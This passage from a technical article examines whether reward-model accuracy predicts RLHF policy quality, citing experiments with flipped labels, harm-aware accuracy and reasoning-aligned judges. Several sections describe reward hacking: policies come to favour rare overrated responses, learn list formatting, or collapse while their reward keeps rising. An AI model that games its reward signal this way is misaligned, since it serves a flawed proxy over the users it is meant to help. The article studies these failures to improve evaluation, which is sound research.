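For example, suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1. Nearly all responses are worth about 0.5, and the reward model scores these correctly, but one response in 10,000 is worth 0 and gets a score of 1. The average error is 0.0001. The reward model misranks about 1 random pair in 5,000, so a test set of 1,000 pairs would probably contain no misranked pairs.

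The damage depends on how hard developers optimise. The table's values come from the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, assuming that the starting policy also writes the bad response once in 10,000 attempts.

| Optimisation | How often the result is the bad response |
|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 0.16% |
| KL penalty, $\beta$ = 0.1 | 1.5% |
| KL penalty, $\beta$ = 0.05 | 69% |
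| No KL penalty | 100% |

The reward model's accuracy is above 99.9% in every row.

### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Examples like these show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy:

1. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each.
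2. They treated one reward model as the ground truth and the other nine as imperfect copies of it. Repeating this for all ten gave 90 combinations.
3. They optimised the same starting policy against each reward model, using best-of-n sampling and PPO without a KL penalty.
4. They compared each imperfect model's accuracy with how much ground-truth reward its policy lost.

Their formal definition of regret for a policy $\pi$ is

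$$\text{Regret} = \frac{J_{\max} - J(\pi)}{J_{\max} - J_{\min}}$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average ground-truth reward, and $J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest values that any policy could reach within the same KL divergence from the start. Nobody can find those two policies in practice, so the team used a substitute, the normalised drop ratio (NDR):

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

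The starting policy is $\pi_0$, and $\pi^*$ is the policy that comes from optimising the ground truth directly with the same settings. A higher ratio is better, despite the name. If optimising the ground truth raises the average reward from 2 to 6, and optimising the imperfect model raises it from 2 to 5, the ratio is 0.75. A ratio of 1 means no loss, and a negative ratio means the policy ended up worse than it started.

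The next table gives Spearman correlations with this ratio. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, so 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| What predicts the policy's result | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Accuracy on responses from the starting policy | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Accuracy with two sampled responses per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
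| Accuracy with five sampled responses per prompt | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Expected calibration error with five responses | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Accuracy clearly helped to predict the result, but reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Expected calibration error predicted almost nothing, which makes sense for best-of-n because it uses only the order of the scores.

Using five responses per prompt instead of two improved the prediction slightly, but by less than the uncertainty in the two-response figures. When the number of responses to score was fixed, using more responses per prompt generally worked better than using more prompts. When the number of noisy pairwise comparisons was fixed instead, this advantage remained for best-of-n but largely disappeared for PPO.

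Testing on the policy's own responses did not consistently help. The quality of the test responses mattered more. The most informative pairs contained a middling response and a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good response and a middling one for PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further, so the reward model's accuracy on very good responses matters more.

The choice of prompts also mattered. Under best-of-n, accuracy on maths prompts correlated at 0.61 with results on maths, while accuracy on the other categories correlated at only 0.24 to 0.34. Under PPO, even accuracy on maths correlated at only 0.15 with results on maths, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt also changes the policy's answers to others.

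### The same accuracy with different kinds of error

Under the earlier assumption that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, accuracy $a$ alone determines what share of any rise in score is a rise in quality:

$$\text{share} = \cos^2\big(180^\circ \times (1-a)\big)$$

The share is 35% at an accuracy of 70% and 65% at 80%. Wen and colleagues calculated this relationship numerically and compared it with their best-of-n results, which included clear outliers. Optimising the other reward models hardly ever reduced the ground-truth reward when the ground truth was the reward model trained on clean labels. But when it was the one trained with 15% of labels flipped, optimising nearly any of the others eventually reduced the ground-truth reward, even at similar accuracy.

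The experiment is probably close to a best case for accuracy. All ten reward models share a base model and a dataset and differ only in how many labels the team flipped at random, so their errors vary mostly in amount. Reward models from different developers also make different kinds of error, such as favouring length or a particular format, and accuracy doesn't distinguish between these. The 90 combinations also come from only ten models, so they provide much less evidence than 90 independent combinations would.

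### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out which errors matter by following where probability goes during policy gradient training. They study a single prompt, exact gradients, very small steps and no KL penalty. In the simplest version, training on one response doesn't generalise to any other. Each response has a logit, a number that the policy exponentiates and rescales to get its probability. During training, the logit of response $y$ grows at the rate

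$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability, $r(y)$ is its score and $\bar r$ is the policy's average score. A response gains ground quickly only if it scores above average and the policy already writes it fairly often.

| Error in the score | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best response | Harmful: the policy can learn to write the bad one |
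| A bad response that the policy often writes scores above average but below the best response | Harmful: the policy can get stuck on it |
| A response's wrong score is below the policy's starting average | Usually benign: the response loses ground anyway |
| A response that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Benign for a limited time: it hardly affects the updates |
| A mediocre response that the policy often writes gets a low score | Can be beneficial: the policy moves to the best response sooner |

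As an exception to the third row, a wrongly low score does harm if the response that receives it is the best one. Training could also raise the probability of a low-scoring response if it closely resembles high-scoring ones.

Training time explains the apparent conflict between the fourth row and the example of the one bad response in 10,000. Shang and colleagues show that training on the wrong reward and training on the true one produce nearly the same policy, as long as the affected responses are rare enough at the start. But how rare they must be depends exponentially on training time, so an error that is harmless in a short run can ruin a long one. With the constants set to 1 and a permitted difference of one percentage point in total probability, the limit is about 1 in a million for one unit of training time and about 1 in 24 billion for two.

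### Getting stuck on mediocre responses

The beneficial errors are the most surprising. Suppose the policy writes the best response 1% of the time and a mediocre one 20% of the time, and spreads the other 79% thinly over many bad responses. The true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1 respectively, the values Shang and colleagues used in their simulations. The policy's average reward is −0.62.

| Score given to the mediocre response | Growth of the best response's logit | Growth of the mediocre response's logit |
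|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (correct) | 0.016 | 0.284 |
| −1 (wrong) | 0.020 | −0.004 |

With the correct score, the mediocre response's logit grows over 17 times as fast as the best response's. The best response becomes less likely at first, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Once the policy writes the mediocre response almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8 and the best response is extremely rare, so training barely moves the policy towards it. With the wrong score, only the best response's logit grows.

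Their main theorem compares training times when the best response has a small enough starting probability $p$. Training on the true reward takes time of at least order $p^{-14/13}$ to get close to the best result, while training on the altered reward takes at most order $p^{-1}$. The time saved by the error therefore grows without limit as $p$ shrinks.

However, the ratio that these bounds guarantee grows only like $p^{-1/13}$, so making the best response 1,000 times rarer raises it by a factor of 1.7. The result also depends on how responses are related. Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre response causes even more delay if learning it makes the best one less likely. If the two are similar, learning the mediocre one doesn't necessarily delay the best one. A decent essay and an excellent one probably have a lot in common, so the problem may be smaller for many language tasks than the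 theorem suggests.

They found a similar effect when they trained a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO on prompts that each imposed two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a full point only if the response met both. When one constraint was much easier for the starting policy, half points could lead the policy to learn only that constraint, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. In other cases with one much easier constraint, however, the policy learned both quickly from half points and failed with the all-or-nothing reward.

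### Harm-aware accuracy

Developers usually can't tell whether a particular mistake is harmful, because they don't know the true rewards. They can check whether the wrongly favoured response scores below the policy's average, which makes the mistake less likely to matter. Shang and colleagues use this to define harm-aware accuracy:

$$\text{HAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\Big[\, r(x_i,y_{r,i}) < \max\big\{ r(x_i,y_{c,i}),\; \bar r(x_i) \big\} \Big]$$

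The term after the sum is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. As before, $y_c$ is the preferred response and $y_r$ the rejected one. $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of a sample of the starting policy's responses to the prompt. If a test example has several rejected responses, $y_r$ is the one with the highest score.

Suppose a reward model gives the preferred response a score of 1 and the rejected one a score of 2. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake. Harm-aware accuracy counts it as a mistake only if the policy's average score is 2 or less.

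The two reward models from the start of this section get different results on this measure. If their scores are evenly spaced and the policy writes all ten responses equally often, the reward model with the mistake at the top still gets 80%, because it scores the worst response well above average. The one with its mistakes at the bottom gets 100%.

If every response in the test set scores below the policy's average, though, the reward model gets 100% harm-aware accuracy however badly it ranks them. This could happen if the test responses come from an older, weaker language model.

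### Thirteen reward models and four policies

Shang and colleagues tested the measure with 13 existing reward models, chosen to cover a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. They used each reward model to train four policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, with 1 to 3 billion parameters each. They ran RLOO three times for each pair of reward model and policy, using UltraFeedback prompts and ArmoRM as the ground-truth reward.

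Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the rise in ground-truth reward better than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also tended to lose less of the possible improvement. Giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to generate did not consistently help.

None of the measures predicted the results well, with all correlations below 0.4 and some negative. With only 13 reward models, correlations below about 0.55 could plausibly be due to chance, so these results can't establish how much better the new measure is. The team found similar trends with GRPO, another set of prompts, a different ground-truth model and a GPT judge, and this consistency is stronger evidence of accuracy's general weakness than any single correlation.

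The correlations are much lower than those in the experiment with flipped labels, probably because these 13 reward models differ in more than the amount of noise in their labels. Models with the same accuracy can therefore make very different errors. The models can also differ in reward variance, which affects how quickly a policy learns.

Part of the problem is the test data. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the results much less accurately than accuracy on examples from the policy's own training set. Wen and colleagues likewise found that the prediction can weaken when the test prompts differ from those used for optimisation.

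### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Generative reward models offer another way to look for hidden errors, because they write out reasons for their choices. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two such judges with nearly identical accuracy. RRM-32B scored 74.7% on HelpSteer3 and 88.5% on RewardBench 2, while Qwen3-14B scored 74.1% and 87.9%. The team used each judge to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed while the other kept improving.

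The judges differed in how they justified their correct verdicts. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each preference, then checked whether the judge's reasons matched it. In one illustration, a user describes freezing during a presentation, and the judge correctly picks the more sympathetic reply, but does so because it has a bulleted list. A policy trained by that judge could plausibly learn to write more lists. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B's reasons didn't match the reference in 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

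A stricter score counts a verdict as correct only if both the choice and the reasons are right. On HelpSteer3, this score had a Pearson correlation of 0.947 with the average result of the trained policies, compared with 0.366 for ordinary accuracy.

These figures seem to rest on only seven reward models, RRM-32B and the six in the next table. RRM-32B has a large influence because its policy collapsed. Recalculating from the published scores without it gives about 0.90 for the stricter score and 0.81 for ordinary accuracy, so most of the apparent advantage on HelpSteer3 comes from a single failed run. That failure is still useful evidence because ordinary accuracy didn't predict it, but it doesn't show that the stricter score would reliably predict other failures.

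Lai and colleagues tested this more directly by training judges with reinforcement learning, rewarding either correct verdicts alone or correct verdicts with matching reasons. The final column shows the trained policy's average score on eight benchmarks, compared with 53.9 before RLHF.

| Judge | RewardBench 2 accuracy | HelpSteer3 accuracy | HelpSteer3, reasons also right | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
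| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 82.7% | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts | 89.2% | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 89.8% | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, no extra training | 87.9% | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts | 88.1% | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 92.0% | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

Training the smaller judge on verdicts raised its RewardBench 2 accuracy by 6.5 points, but the policy trained with it was slightly worse. Training on both verdicts and reasons improved the policy at both judge sizes, by about two points over training on verdicts alone.

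Some of this benefit may come from copying a stronger model, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations used in training, usually after seeing which response should win. When scoring the benchmark, it also decided whether a judge's reasons matched the reference. Its decisions agreed well with people's on 53 examples (F1 of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a preference can have several valid justifications, so a sound judgement could fail the test. A judge's written reasons may also differ from what determined its verdict.

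### Checking benchmarks against trained policies

Papers introducing newer benchmarks provide some evidence that the scores predict useful results. Lai and colleagues describe two examples. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the PPE benchmark and compared its results with the performance of policies trained by DPO. DPO uses a fixed set of responses, so the policy has less opportunity to search for ones that the reward model overrates. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used new human prompts and harder questions. It found that benchmark scores correlated strongly with best-of-n results but often failed to predict results after RLHF.

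Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) checked their benchmark, *Personalized RewardBench*, with both best-of-n and PPO. It has 2,830 questions from individual users, each with a list of what that user wants from an answer. For each question, a language model wrote one response that followed the list (the preferred response) and one that avoided it (the rejected response). Human annotators rated both highly for general quality, although the rejected responses scored somewhat lower. The preferred responses averaged about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's wishes, and the rejected ones about 1.5. No reward model in the main comparison got above 76% accuracy in any of the three subject areas.

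For the check, the team used six reward models to select among 16 responses from a very small policy (half a billion parameters) and to train that policy with PPO. Another language model then scored how well the responses met each user's wishes, from 0 to 1. The starting policy averaged 0.14. The accuracy column below is a simple average over the three subject areas.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Best-of-16 | PPO |
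|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

Of the six reward models, the most accurate produced the best results with both best-of-n and PPO, but the least accurate came a close second on both. Two of the others made the policy worse under PPO. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and results was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. A random ordering of six models would produce a correlation at least that high about a third of the time for best-of-n and about a quarter of the time for PPO.

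The evidence is too weak to support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that their benchmark strongly predicts a policy's performance. Its correlations were higher than those of two older personalised benchmarks, which ranged from 0.03 to 0.14, but they were calculated from only six reward models. The reported confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy are narrow because there were many test questions, and they don't account for the much larger uncertainty from having so few reward models. The PPO runs also had no KL penalty, so the results may depend heavily on which reward models the small policy happened to exploit.

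### The case for measuring accuracy anyway

Measuring pairwise accuracy takes little compute, while testing a reward model by training a policy takes a full training run for each candidate. If the policy is bad, researchers also can't tell from that alone whether the reward model or the training algorithm is at fault, as Wen and colleagues point out. Accuracy at least avoids this problem because it measures the reward model by itself.

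Accuracy also has theoretical support. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-n sampling. Real reward models are far from perfect, but the correlation of 0.75 in the experiment with flipped labels suggests that accuracy can still be a good guide when errors are mostly random noise.

Accuracy probably works better for rejecting poor reward models than for choosing among good ones. The reward models behind the low HelpSteer3 correlation in *R-Align* all scored between about 73% and 76%. Within such a narrow range, the kind of errors a model makes can easily matter more than how many it makes. Filtering by accuracy can also fail, since it would have wrongly rejected InternLM2 1.8B.

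### Stand-ins for human judgement

Most of these experiments measure success with another model's scores, so they don't directly test whether the policy became better aligned with people. Researchers who use a reward model as the ground truth generally make it much larger than the reward models they are testing. Coste and colleagues explain that this imitates real conditions, in which human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. In the experiment with flipped labels, the ground-truth model had the same size and base model as the others, which made it unusually easy to imitate.

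In the *R-Align* results, scores on maths and coding benchmarks, which don't depend on a judge's taste, mostly fell or stayed about the same during RLHF. The overall gains came mainly from conversation benchmarks with automated judges, such as Arena-Hard v2.

Ma and colleagues compared their automated judge with people, and the two favoured the same response in 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs. But in those pairs, one response was designed to follow the user's wishes and the other to avoid them. Telling apart two trained policies that both try to satisfy the user is harder, and the 97.5% agreement doesn't show how well the judge can do that.
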